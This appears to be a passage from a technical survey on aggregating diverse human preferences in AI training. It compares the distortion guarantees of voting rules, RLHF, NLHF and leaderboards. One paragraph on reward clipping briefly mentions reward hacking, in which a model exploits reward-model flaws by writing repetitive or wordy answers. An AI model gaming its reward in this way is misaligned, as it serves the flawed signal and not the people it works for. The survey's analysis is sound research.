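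This is a serious limitation for AI systems, because people who ask the same question, such as the earlier one about a drug interaction, often have very different stakes in the answer. The metric model is more plausible when people care about something to a similar degree but disagree about how much of it they want, as with the length or formality of an answer. It is less plausible when an answer contains something that some people don't mind and others find unacceptable, such as a joke about a religion.

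Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, note that the assumption can also fail when costs grow faster than distance. If each cost is the square of a distance, the total costs in Ana and Ben's first situation become 1 for X and 5 for Y, so the ratio rises from 3 to 5.

Adding a large enough constant to everyone's costs would make any set of preferences fit the model. For example, if all costs lie between 1 and 3, the inequality always holds, because any three costs add up to at least 3. But then no alternative can cost more than three times as much as another, so every alternative meets a guarantee of 3, and the guarantee doesn't help us choose between them.

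Cai and colleagues defend the model by arguing that the guarantee holds in every space that fits the rankings, so it doesn't depend on a particular map of people's opinions. This helps if a suitable space exists but is unknown, but not if people's costs fit no space. Charikar and colleagues accept that spatial models describe most real situations imperfectly, but cite evidence that they can be more accurate than other models. That evidence comes from elections, not from judgements of AI responses.

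### Rules that work with or without a common space

A developer who is unsure whether people's values can be placed in a common space can't rely on plurality veto alone. Suppose that 99 people rank P > Q > R, 99 rank R > Q > P, one ranks Q > P > R and one ranks Q > R > P. P and R each have 99 first places and 100 last places, so both run out of points and Q wins. In the metric model, Q's total distance from the people is at most three times that of the best response. Under the unit-sum convention, however, the first 198 people may care only about their favourites while the other two are indifferent. Q's total utility is then ⅔ and P's is 99⅔, a distortion of 149.5, whereas plurality's distortion with three responses is never more than 5.5.

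Conversely, the best lotteries for unit-sum utilities, the harmonic rule and the Stable Lottery Rule, have infinite metric distortion. Both always give every alternative some probability, even one that everybody ranks last, and that alternative may be arbitrarily far from everyone.

Gkatzelis and colleagues designed two rules that do well under either assumption:

- **Pruned Plurality Veto** discards alternatives with very few first places and runs plurality veto on the rest. Its metric distortion can be as close to 9 as we like, and its unit-sum distortion is of order m², the best possible for a deterministic rule.
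- **Truncated Harmonic** usually picks the plurality veto winner. With a small probability, it instead picks an alternative that a randomly chosen person prefers to that winner, favouring those the person ranks highest. Its metric distortion can be as close to 3 as we like, and its unit-sum distortion is at most of order √m log m, not far above the best possible order of √m.

In both cases, getting closer to the metric limit worsens the unit-sum guarantee by a constant factor. Some loss is unavoidable for deterministic rules, because Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that any such rule with a metric distortion of exactly 3 must have a unit-sum distortion of at least order m^2.5.

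### Noisy choices favour different rules

All the guarantees so far assume that people rank alternatives without mistakes. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, drop this assumption. In their main model, person i ranks x above y with probability

1 / (1 + (d(i, x) / d(i, y))^θ).

A higher θ means fewer mistakes. When θ is 2 and y is twice as far from a person as x, the person prefers x 80% of the time.

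The random dictator rule then does badly when there are many alternatives. Suppose that everyone is at distance 1 from the best response and distance 10 from each of 100 others. With θ at 2, a person prefers the best response to any one rival 99% of the time. But there is a 50% chance that one of the 100 rivals is the person's first choice, so the random dictator rule picks a poor response half the time and has a distortion of 5.5. In a large population, the best response almost certainly wins every majority contest, so the Copeland rule picks it.

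Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that the same pattern holds in the worst case. The last column of the table gives their results for large populations.

| Rule | Unit-sum utilities, exact rankings | Metric costs, exact rankings | Metric costs, noisy rankings (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Order m² | 2m − 1 | Order m |
| Borda | Infinite | 2m − 1 | Bounded by a constant |
| Copeland | Infinite | 5 | At most 2 |
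| Random dictator | Order m^1.5 | 3 | At least order √m |
| Plurality veto | At least order n/m | 3 | At least order m^(1/3) |

Plurality veto loses its guarantee because it relies on people's first choices and the alternatives they like least, and ignores most of the rest of each ranking. Copeland and Borda compare all pairs of alternatives, so individual mistakes largely average out. As with the noisy ballots described earlier, the mistakes also carry information about strength of preference, which is how Copeland's guarantee can improve from 5 to 2. Borda's advantage depends on enough noise, and if θ is 4, its distortion grows in proportion to √m.

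In this model, a person's chance of making a mistake depends on the ratio of their distances from the two responses, so someone at distances 1 and 2 is as likely to make one as someone at distances 100 and 200. The Bradley–Terry formula used to train language models depends instead on the difference between two utilities, so these bounds do not directly apply to it.

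## How much is lost when a model learns from people's pairwise comparisons?

People make more mistakes when they find two responses nearly equal, so their choices carry some information about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues worked out how much this helps when everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. Their bounds hold without a common space or unit-sum utilities. They depend on β, which is higher when people choose more reliably, and unlike the classical bounds for exact rankings, they don't grow with the number of responses. When β is large, the best methods can lose a factor of about β/2, and standard RLHF a factor of about β.

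### The model

Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of m responses to a single prompt, and different people's utilities need not be related. The developer repeatedly draws a pair of responses at random and asks a randomly chosen person which is better. That person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the person's utility, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function, and β is the same for everyone.

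With unlimited comparisons, the developer learns the win rate of every pair exactly. The win rate of x against y, written p(x, y), is the probability that a person picks x over y, averaged over the whole population. The developer uses the win rates to choose a response or a lottery over responses. For now, we assume that the trained model may move as far from the reference policy as the method requires.

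The goal is to choose the response x with the highest average utility, U(x). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for this goal. A person's choices depend only on the differences between their utilities, so adding 0.1 to both of Ana's utilities would not change the data. It would not change the order of the averages either, but it could change which response is best for the worst-off person. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's utilities gives the same order for every set of utilities that fits the data.

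### What a noisy choice reveals

Suppose β is 5 and a large population contains equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Chloe from the first example. Ana and Ben each have utilities of 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y, while Chloe has 0 for X and 1 for Y. People like Ana and Ben choose X only 73% of the time, because they prefer it only slightly. People like Chloe choose Y more than 99% of the time. X therefore wins 49% of all comparisons, and the developer correctly picks Y, even though two-thirds of the population prefer X.

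This would always work if the probability of choosing X rose linearly with the utility difference, because X's win rate would then exceed one-half exactly when X had the higher average utility. But the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows. At a β of 5, a utility difference of 0.2 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 73%. A difference of 1, five times as large, raises it from 50% to 99%, only about twice the increase. Strong preferences therefore count for too little compared with weak ones.

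The problem gets worse as people become more reliable. At a β of 10, people like Ana and Ben choose X 88% of the time. People like Chloe already chose Y almost every time, so their choices barely change. X now wins 59% of comparisons, and the developer wrongly picks it. X starts winning most comparisons at a β of about 5.4.

Halpern and colleagues explain that this is a general limit on what win rates can reveal. Unless choice probabilities are linear in the utility difference, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities, even when there are only two responses. For example, let β be 5 and suppose 32% of people have utility 1 for A and 0 for B, while the other 68% have 0 for A and 0.2 for B. Each response wins half the comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But A's average utility is 0.32, while B's is 0.14.

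More data of the same kind cannot tell these two populations apart. A developer would need other evidence, such as repeated answers from the same person or the time people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate average preferences.

### RLHF picks the Borda winner

RLHF's reward scores follow the Borda order, which ranks responses by average win rate, if each response can have any score and the data are unlimited. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

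1. At the best fit, no small change to r(x) can improve the predictions. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the predicted average win rate of x must equal its actual average win rate.
2. The predicted average win rate of x is the average of σ(r(x) − r(z)) over the opponents z that the developer draws. This is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a higher score always goes with a higher average win rate.

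Halpern and colleagues trace the first step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. If there is no limit on how far the policy may move, RLHF puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which is the Borda winner. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also favours responses in Borda order.

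The result also matters for rankings of AI models. Visitors to LM Arena compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its leaderboard therefore ranks models by Borda score, which may not match how useful the models are to people on average.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with summaries of three lengths. After rescaling to our range, the utilities of three equally large groups are:

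| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second group | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

At a β of 4, the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so Borda picks it and the distortion is 1.33. A maximal lottery also picks it with certainty, because it beats every other summary. Changing the voting rule would not help here, because the win rates don't fully reflect how much the first two groups care.

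Shirali and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as alternatives and estimated their utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda ranked the third answer first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. This is weak evidence about AI training, since people don't have to agree on one answer about their own cars.

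### Limiting the loss with straight lines

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage from the curve by enclosing it between straight lines. Let s = σ(β) − ½. This is how far a person's chance of choosing the better response rises above one-half when the utility difference is 1. Their linearisation lemma states that, for any two responses x and y,

s·U(x) − (β/4)·U(y) ≤ p(x, y) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·U(x) − s·U(y).

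To prove the upper limit, take one person and let d be the size of the difference between their two utilities.

- If the person prefers x, their chance of choosing it is at most ½ + (β/4)d, because the curve is steepest where the utilities are equal, and its slope there is β/4.
- If the person prefers y, their chance of choosing x is at most ½ − s·d, because on that side the curve lies below the straight line joining its midpoint to its lower end.

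Since s is never larger than β/4, the person's chance of choosing x is at most ½ + (β/4)u(x) − s·u(y) in both cases. Averaging this bound over everyone gives the upper limit, and swapping x and y gives the lower one.

The guarantee for maximal lotteries follows in one step. On average, a maximal lottery π wins at least half of its comparisons against any single response, including the best one, x*. The upper limit then gives 0 ≤ (β/4)·U(π) − s·U(x*), and so

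U(x*) / U(π) ≤ (β/4) / s = (β/2)(1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This ratio, K, is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.35 when β is 4.6, and 5.0 when β is 10. For large β, it is close to β/2.

NLHF has the same guarantee, because its equilibrium is a maximal lottery when the policy is unconstrained. It also keeps the guarantee under a KL constraint, where RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. But the guarantee applies to the exact equilibrium, which training only approximates in practice by having the model compete against earlier versions of itself.

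### Why no method can guarantee less

If each person answers only one question and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below K. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which every pairwise comparison splits people evenly.

At a β of 5, for example, let 2.47% of people have utility 1 for a response a and 0 for everything else. The other 97.53% have utility 0 for a and 0.01 for every other response. When a meets any rival, the small group chooses a 99.33% of the time and everyone else chooses it 48.75% of the time. The win rate of a is therefore

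0.0247 × 0.9933 + 0.9753 × 0.4875 = 0.50.

Contests between any two of the other responses are also even, because each person values those responses equally. But the average utility of a is 0.0247, about 2.53 times the 0.00975 for each of the others.

The developer would see the same data if any other response were the special one. Any rule must give some response a probability of 1/m or less, and that response may be a. With 100 responses, the distortion is then at least 2.50. As the number of responses grows and the majority's utility of 0.01 shrinks towards 0, the distortion approaches K, which is about 2.53 here.

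The utilities in this example are tiny, and picking the wrong response lowers average utility by only about 0.015. Alipour and Goyal see a general weakness here, because people's comparisons depend on the difference in utility, while distortion is a ratio. At a β of 5, a response worth 0.01 to everyone beats a worthless one in only 51% of comparisons, but the ratio between their utilities is infinite. The absolute loss can be larger, though. In the earlier example with 32% and 68% of the population, comparisons split evenly even though A's average utility is 0.18 higher than B's, and 2.3 times as large.

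The argument changes if each person answers more than one question, because the pattern of a person's answers contains information that win rates leave out. Suppose that everyone in the population split 2.47% to 97.53% compares a with two different rivals, and that their mistakes are independent. Then a wins both comparisons 25.6% of the time, while any other response in its place would win both exactly 25% of the time. With enough data, a rule that used this pattern could identify a.

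Gölz and colleagues therefore add a condition when people answer two or more questions. The lower limit then covers every rule that gives a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses all its contests, as Borda and maximal lotteries do. Raising the majority's 0.01 very slightly makes *a* lose every contest, so these rules choose it with probability at most 1/m even though it is the best response. The condition seems reasonable in most settings, since a developer would struggle to defend a response that loses to every alternative.

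Existing datasets often come close to one question per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* cites an early LM Arena dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

### How much more Borda can lose

A maximal lottery competes directly with the best response. Borda compares the two only indirectly, through their results against other responses, and so its guarantee is weaker. Let W be the Borda winner and let q be the average utility of a randomly drawn opponent. Gölz and colleagues apply the linearisation lemma twice:

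1. Average win rates are one-half overall, so W's is at least one-half. The upper limit then gives q ≤ K·U(W), which means that the typical opponent cannot be much better than W.
2. W's average win rate is at least as high as that of the best response x*. Applying the upper limit to W and the lower limit to x* gives U(x*) ≤ K·U(W) + (K − 1)·q.

Together, these steps give U(x*) ≤ K²·U(W), so Borda's distortion is at most K², which is of order β².

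Alipour and Goyal have since improved this to 2K, which grows only in proportion to β. They compare both W and x* with an imaginary response that is worthless to everyone. Against any opponent y, W's win rate exceeds the worthless response's by at most (β/4)·U(W), and x*'s win rate exceeds the worthless response's by at least s·(U(x*) − U(y)). Averaging over opponents gives U(x*) ≤ K·U(W) + q, and by step 1, the right-hand side is at most 2K·U(W). The older bound of K² is still smaller when β is below about 3.8.

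Gölz and colleagues also prove that Borda's distortion can come close to β, twice what a maximal lottery can lose. A version of their population at a β of 5 has three responses and three groups:

| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Both a and c split their contests with b evenly. If almost every comparison involves b, the Borda scores of a and c are therefore almost equal, and c wins if the largest group likes it very slightly more. But a is about 3.5 times as good as c, because a is 1.37 times as good as b and b is 2.53 times as good as c. In a direct contest, a beats c with 50.9% of the vote, so a maximal lottery never picks c. Alipour and Goyal note that the same thing can happen when b appears in no more comparisons than other responses, if there are many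 identical copies of b.

The next table compares the guarantees. Its last column combines the best lower limit from Gölz and colleagues with the smaller of K² and 2K.

| β | Chance of choosing a response that is better by 0.1 | Chance if it is better by 1 | Worst case for a maximal lottery or NLHF | Worst case for Borda or RLHF lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 and 1.17 |
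| 4.6 | 61% | 99% | 2.35 | 3.15 and 4.69 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 and 10.00 |

Plurality can do much worse than Borda when choices are noisy. Alipour and Goyal study voters who give complete rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. With 100 responses and a β of 4.6, plurality can lose a factor of more than 48. This happens through the spoiler effect, when about 2% of people want one response and everyone else likes the other 99 equally and splits their votes among them. Plurality veto, which had the best possible guarantee for distances, can lose a factor of at least (β ln m)/6 over a wide range of β, a bound that grows slowly with the number of responses, m.

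The Copeland rule has the same upper limit as Borda, 2K. However, any deterministic rule that uses only the winner of each contest, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, must lose a factor of at least about (5/8)β when β is large. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice for each pair therefore gives up some of the protection that a maximal lottery offers. Alipour and Goyal leave open how well the best deterministic rule can do with exact margins.

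### How reliable are real raters?

The worst case gets worse as raters become more careful. As β grows, their choices approach exact rankings, which don't measure strength of preference, and K grows without limit. K approaches 1 as β approaches 0, and the win rates then identify almost exactly which response has the highest average utility.

Very noisy raters are still a poor choice, because these bounds assume unlimited data and noisier raters require more of it. When β is small, a response's win rate differs from one-half by about β/4 times the difference in average utility. If β is 0.1 and one response is better by 0.1 on average, it wins only 50.25% of comparisons. The win rate measured in a sample of 40,000 comparisons is typically off by the same 0.25 percentage points, so the developer would need several times as many comparisons to be confident about a single pair.

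To get a plausible value of β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. The formula then gives a β of ln 99, just under 4.6, and NLHF's distortion is at most about 2.34. They call this quite a reasonable worst-case guarantee. But the 1% is an assumption, and the guarantee also relies on people making most of their mistakes when the two responses are close in utility. If raters instead misclick on 1% of all comparisons, however large the utility difference, their mistakes carry no information about how strongly they feel.

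To estimate β, a developer needs to know how consistent each person is. Overall win rates cannot show this, because they don't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from strong preferences that conflict. Repeating a question helps, because the Bradley–Terry formula implies that

ln(share of times x wins / share of times y wins) = β × (u(x) − u(y)).

If someone chooses the better of two responses 49 times out of 50, the log-odds of that choice are about 3.9. The estimate of β is then 3.9 if the two responses are the best and worst possible, but 7.8 if they differ by only half the full range. The estimate therefore depends on which responses count as 0 and 1. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

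Raters may also differ in reliability, but the model gives everyone the same β. Suppose an expert has a β of 10, a novice has a β of 1, and each has a utility difference of 0.1 between two responses. The expert chooses the better one 73.1% of the time and the novice 52.5%. The expert's preference therefore moves the win rate about nine times as far from 50%, although both people care equally.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* simulates how the loss varies with β by generating Bradley–Terry choices from real ratings, with β set to values from ½ to infinity. At a β of 4, the mean distortion under NLHF for whichever group fared worst was about 1.27 with coffee ratings and 1.32 with ratings of completions. The worst case for a population as a whole at that β is 2.07. Removing the noise did not always reduce distortion. For one method that takes account of groups,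 the same measure for completions was 1.059 at a β of 4 and 1.069 when people made no mistakes.

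## How do the training data and the limit on changing the model affect the error?

The bounds in the previous section mostly assume that training may turn the model into any policy. In practice, developers keep the model close to the reference policy and collect far more comparisons of some responses than of others. These choices affect RLHF much more than NLHF. When the comparison data differ greatly from what the reference policy produces, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while NLHF's earlier guarantee still holds.

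### What a KL constraint allows

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π_ref is the sum, over all responses x, of

π(x) × ln(π(x) / π_ref(x)).

A KL constraint requires the model's KL divergence from the reference policy to be at most some number τ. If the model always gives response x, this divergence is ln(1/π_ref(x)), where π_ref(x) is the probability that the reference policy gives x. That is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the reference policy gives x half the time, and about 13.8 if it gives x one time in a million.

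A reference policy might give responses a and b about half the time each and c one time in a million. If the limit τ is ln 2, training can move all the probability to a or all of it to b, but it can raise c's probability to only about 7%, even if everyone prefers c.

Gölz and colleagues compare each training method with the best policy that satisfies the same constraint, since no method could do better than that policy. They fix τ, the limit on distance from the reference model, in advance. If the limit were instead set by how far each method moved the model, a method that never changed the model would be compared only with itself and would have a perfect distortion of 1.

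Developers usually penalise KL divergence from the reference policy instead of capping it. Gölz and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent, because the policy that is best under a penalty is also best under a cap equal to that policy's own divergence. An upper bound for capped training therefore also holds for penalised training, as long as the benchmark diverges no further from the reference policy than the trained policy does.

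### How RLHF's loss can grow exponentially

Gölz and colleagues show the danger with three kinds of response. In this version, β is 10 and one person in 2,000 disagrees with everyone else:

| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

Response c is the best, and a is about 200 times as good as b. Now let c appear in the comparison data e^10 times as often as a or b, or about 22,000 times. Almost everything the developer learns about a and b then comes from their contests with c, which has three consequences:

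1. The majority's preference for a over b barely shows. These people choose c over b 99.995% of the time and c over a 99.988% of the time, because the logistic curve is almost flat at such large differences.
2. The tiny minority has more influence. It nearly always chooses b over c, but it is indifferent between a and c and chooses a only half the time. Overall, b beats c in 5.5 comparisons out of 10,000 and a beats c in only 3.7.
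3. The fit gives b a higher reward than a. Its scores imply that a would beat b 42% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. Direct contests between a and b are so rare that this mistake hardly affects the fit.

The mistake does no harm if training can make the model give c, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. With τ at ln 2, RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b, while the best allowed policy moves it to a. The distortion approaches 200 as c's probability under the reference policy approaches zero.

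In the general proof, the minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β) and a is worth 1/β to the majority. The average utility of a is then e^β/(10β) times that of b. This ratio is 220 when β is 10 and about 21,800 when β is 15, but 2.2 at the more plausible β of 4.6. Shrinking the minority from 9% to 3.3% at that β raises the ratio to about 6.4, which is far from catastrophic but well above NLHF's worst case of 2.35.

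The example also requires c to be extraordinarily rare. If the reference policy gives c one time in a million, RLHF can raise this to about 7%. Because c is much better than the other two responses, it then provides much of the achievable utility, and the distortion is only about 1.25. Even if c's original probability is 10^−40, the distortion is about 20, a tenth of the limit.

### Why NLHF keeps its guarantee

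The best allowed policy, which is the benchmark, is one of the opponents in NLHF's equilibrium, so the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against it. The linearisation lemma then limits the distortion to K (about β/2 for large β), as it did for maximal lotteries. The proof needs only that the set of allowed policies is closed and contains every mixture of its members, so the guarantee also holds for alternatives to KL divergence that keep a model close to its reference and meet these conditions.

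In the three-response example, NLHF compares a and b directly. Since a wins 73% of the time, NLHF moves the probability to a. How often a pair appears in the data doesn't matter, because its true win rate is the same whether it makes up half of the comparisons or a billionth.

That holds only with unlimited data. If c is 22,000 times as common as a and b, and the developer draws both responses in each pair independently, only about one in 240 million comparisons is between a and b, so no real dataset would show the 73%. The finite-sample guarantee of Gölz and colleagues has an error term that grows as the rarest response becomes rarer, so lopsided data also affects NLHF, but through sampling error instead of distortion.

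### When the two responses in a pair are related

Developers don't always draw the two responses independently. For example, they might compare each new version of a model only with the version before it. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit, whatever the value of β, even without a KL constraint.

Their proof uses a chain of responses and three equally large groups. When β is 5, the chain begins like this:

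| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

With each new response, one of the happiest groups loses all its utility, and the other two groups gain less than that in total. Average utility falls, but two-thirds of the people prefer the new response, and the logistic curve understates the remaining third's loss. The new response therefore wins most of its comparisons with the previous one.

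If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise at every step, and RLHF picks the last response. The average utility of that response approaches zero as the chain grows, but the decline is slow at first, and the distortion is only 1.26 after four responses. NLHF's guarantee still holds if all the other pairs appear at least occasionally, because the last response does not have to beat the first when the two are compared directly.

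### RLHF with clipped rewards

Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Oko and colleagues answered this at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning for a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before the developer trains the policy on them. Some developers already do this to discourage reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model, for instance by writing repetitive or wordy answers, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes.

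Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch between the data and the reference policy by a number B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the worst-case distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. Some loss from a mismatch is therefore unavoidable, but it grows slowly. B is 6.9 for a thousandfold mismatch and 13.8 for a millionfold mismatch, so the loss roughly doubles between them.

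With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is of order β. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* states this result for the case where β is at least 1, the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the reference policy, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. NLHF's worst case is also of order β, so RLHF can then be worse only by a constant factor, whose size the result doesn't give.

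Together, the two papers show that RLHF's exponential loss requires a severe mismatch between the data and the reference policy, as well as disagreement between people. The summary by Oko and colleagues for general readers goes further and presents the result as theoretical support for using RLHF. That seems fair for a developer who clips rewards and compares pairs of the reference model's own answers, but the result for matching distributions does not cover pairs as closely related as those in the chain.

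To rely on these results, a developer would need to know where its comparison data came from. If both responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference policy, B is zero by design. Many datasets instead contain answers from other models or from people. The developer can compute how likely its own model was to write each of these answers, but may be unable to find out how likely the original source was to do so. A mismatch can also develop during training if the developer collects new comparisons from the updated model while still penalising distance from the original one.

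Estimating B also requires deciding which answers count as the same response. The exact wording of a long answer almost always has a tiny probability, so comparing exact texts could show a huge mismatch between two models that express the same ideas in different words.

### Near-duplicate responses

Adding paraphrases of a response can change which response RLHF chooses, even when the developer compares every pair equally often. Each paraphrase makes comparisons with that response count for more in the other responses' Borda scores.

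In the first voting example, with 23 people, adding a paraphrase of one alternative changes Borda's choice. With three alternatives, C has an average win rate of 54.3% and B has 52.2%, so Borda picks C. B beats C by 13 to 10, so adding a paraphrase of C that everyone considers equally good gives B a second win by the same margin and raises its average to 53.6%. C's average falls to 52.9% because C only ties with its paraphrase. Borda now picks B, although nobody's opinion has changed.

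A developer can often find and merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is sensitive to near-copies and proposed a weighted fit that is not. It works as follows:

1. Represent every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together.
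2. Give each candidate response a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other candidate.
3. Multiply each comparison's influence on the fit by the weights of both responses.

If A, B and C each started with a third of the space, C and its paraphrase would split C's third. B's two wins over them would together count as one, and C would lead again.

The correction depends on how well similarity is measured. "Take this with food" and "Don't take this with food" use almost the same words, and a measure that rated them as similar would lead the correction to treat opposite advice as duplication. Switching to a maximal lottery does not fully solve the problem either. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. NLHF's bound on distortion still holds, since it applies to any set of responses.

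### Overruling a unanimous preference

The analysis so far has assumed that each response could have any reward, but a real reward model calculates every reward from the same parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that such a model can misrank two responses even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

A reward model that scores answers only by length can rank them wrongly even when everyone agrees. For example, suppose three answers have 10, 20 and 200 words, and everyone prefers the 20-word answer to the 10-word one and both to the 200-word one. If each pair appears equally often in the training data, the best Bradley–Terry fit subtracts about 0.023 points per word. The 10-word answer therefore scores higher than the 20-word one, and the model predicts that it wins 56% of their comparisons, when it actually wins none.

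Fitting produces this mistake because the other two comparisons involve much larger differences in length, and getting those right improves the predictions far more than getting the small difference right.

Adding a second feature, such as whether the answer is complete, could fix this example. But Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended it from weighted sums of features to richer reward models. Neither result shows how often a reward model overrules a unanimous preference in practice. Unanimity is rare anyway, and Halpern and colleagues study it mainly because every standard voting rule follows it. But a reward model that can overrule everyone might also overrule a large majority.

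### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards such as LM Arena use the same fit to rank whole language models. They have no reference policy to stay close to, but the choice of which models to compare still affects the error.

A model's score depends partly on which opponents it meets, because visitors bring different tasks and tastes. If every visitor had the same underlying preferences, a single set of scores would predict the win rate of every pair, and the choice of pairs would not matter. Writing in 2025, Gölz and colleagues found it concerning that the site showed new and highly ranked models more often than others. Their chain example implies that, for some ways of choosing pairs, another model on the list could be more useful than the top one by an arbitrarily large factor.

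Near-duplicates are a risk here too, since companies often release several versions of one model. If A, B and C in the earlier example were language models, C would rank first until its maker entered an almost identical version, and then B would rank first. A company could also gain by entering extra copies of a model that its flagship beats more easily than rival models do.

Gölz and colleagues ask whether the Copeland rule or a maximal lottery would be more reliable. Both depend on each pair's win rate and not on how often the pair appears, but they need enough direct contests between every two models. A maximal lottery would also give each model a probability instead of a rank, and many of those probabilities might be zero.

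## How large is the error on average when people's values are random?

The largest losses so far occur in populations that researchers constructed to make a rule fail. Average distortion instead measures a rule's loss when people's utilities are drawn from a stated probability distribution, and this loss depends heavily on the distribution. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, a developer choosing for 1,000 people can pick one of ten responses at random and lose less than 3% of the achievable utility. If nearly all utilities are 0 and a very few are 1, every voting rule loses a factor that grows in proportion to the number of responses.

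### Impartial culture

The standard random model independently draws a utility for every person and every alternative from one probability distribution, F. People then rank the alternatives by utility and break ties at random. Since no alternative has an advantage, each person is equally likely to have any of the possible rankings (3,628,800 for ten alternatives). Social choice theorists call this model of rankings impartial culture.

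Boutilier and colleagues show that a weaker assumption also leads to impartial culture. One person's utilities may depend on each other, for instance because they must add up to 1, as long as the distribution treats all alternatives alike. Different people's utilities must still be independent.

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) use this model in *Beyond the worst case* to study average distortion, which is the expected average utility of the best alternative divided by that of the chosen one. For a family of distributions, they take the largest ratio for any distribution in it. Average distortion cannot exceed worst-case distortion. For example, a rule that obtains at least half of the achievable utility in every population also obtains at least half on average.

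### The best rule for a known distribution

A developer who knows F can calculate the expected utility to a person of the alternative they rank in each place. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the best voting rule uses these expected utilities as points. A first place earns the expected utility of a person's favourite, a second place earns that of their second choice, and so on. An alternative's points then add up to its expected total utility given the ballots, so no other rule can do better on average. Rules that give fixed points for each place, including plurality and Borda, are called scoring rules.

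When F is uniform between 0 and 1, the best rule is Borda, even though its distortion is infinite in the classical worst case. One person's m utilities divide the range into m + 1 gaps, which all have the same expected length. With four alternatives, the expected utilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which fall in equal steps, as Borda's points do. The result also favours standard RLHF, which in its simplest form ranks responses in Borda order.

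Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, independently found a similar result and worked out how the points depend on the shape of F. If higher utilities are always rarer than lower ones, people's top choices tend to be far apart in value and their bottom choices close together, so the best rule is closer to plurality. If higher utilities are always more common, the best rule is closer to negative voting, in which each person votes against the alternative they like least. If people find most alternatives either very good or very bad, the largest gaps in points should be in the middle of the ranking.

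For example, suppose F is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most utilities are low and a few are high. With three alternatives, the expected utilities of a person's first, second and third choices are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third, so the best rule gives 3 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. For the 23 people in the first voting example, this rule picks B, with 33 points against 31 for C and 28 for A, whereas Borda picks C.

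Apesteguia and colleagues also considered a developer who wants to help the worst-off person instead of raising the average. The best rule is then approximately a scoring rule that is closer to negative voting.

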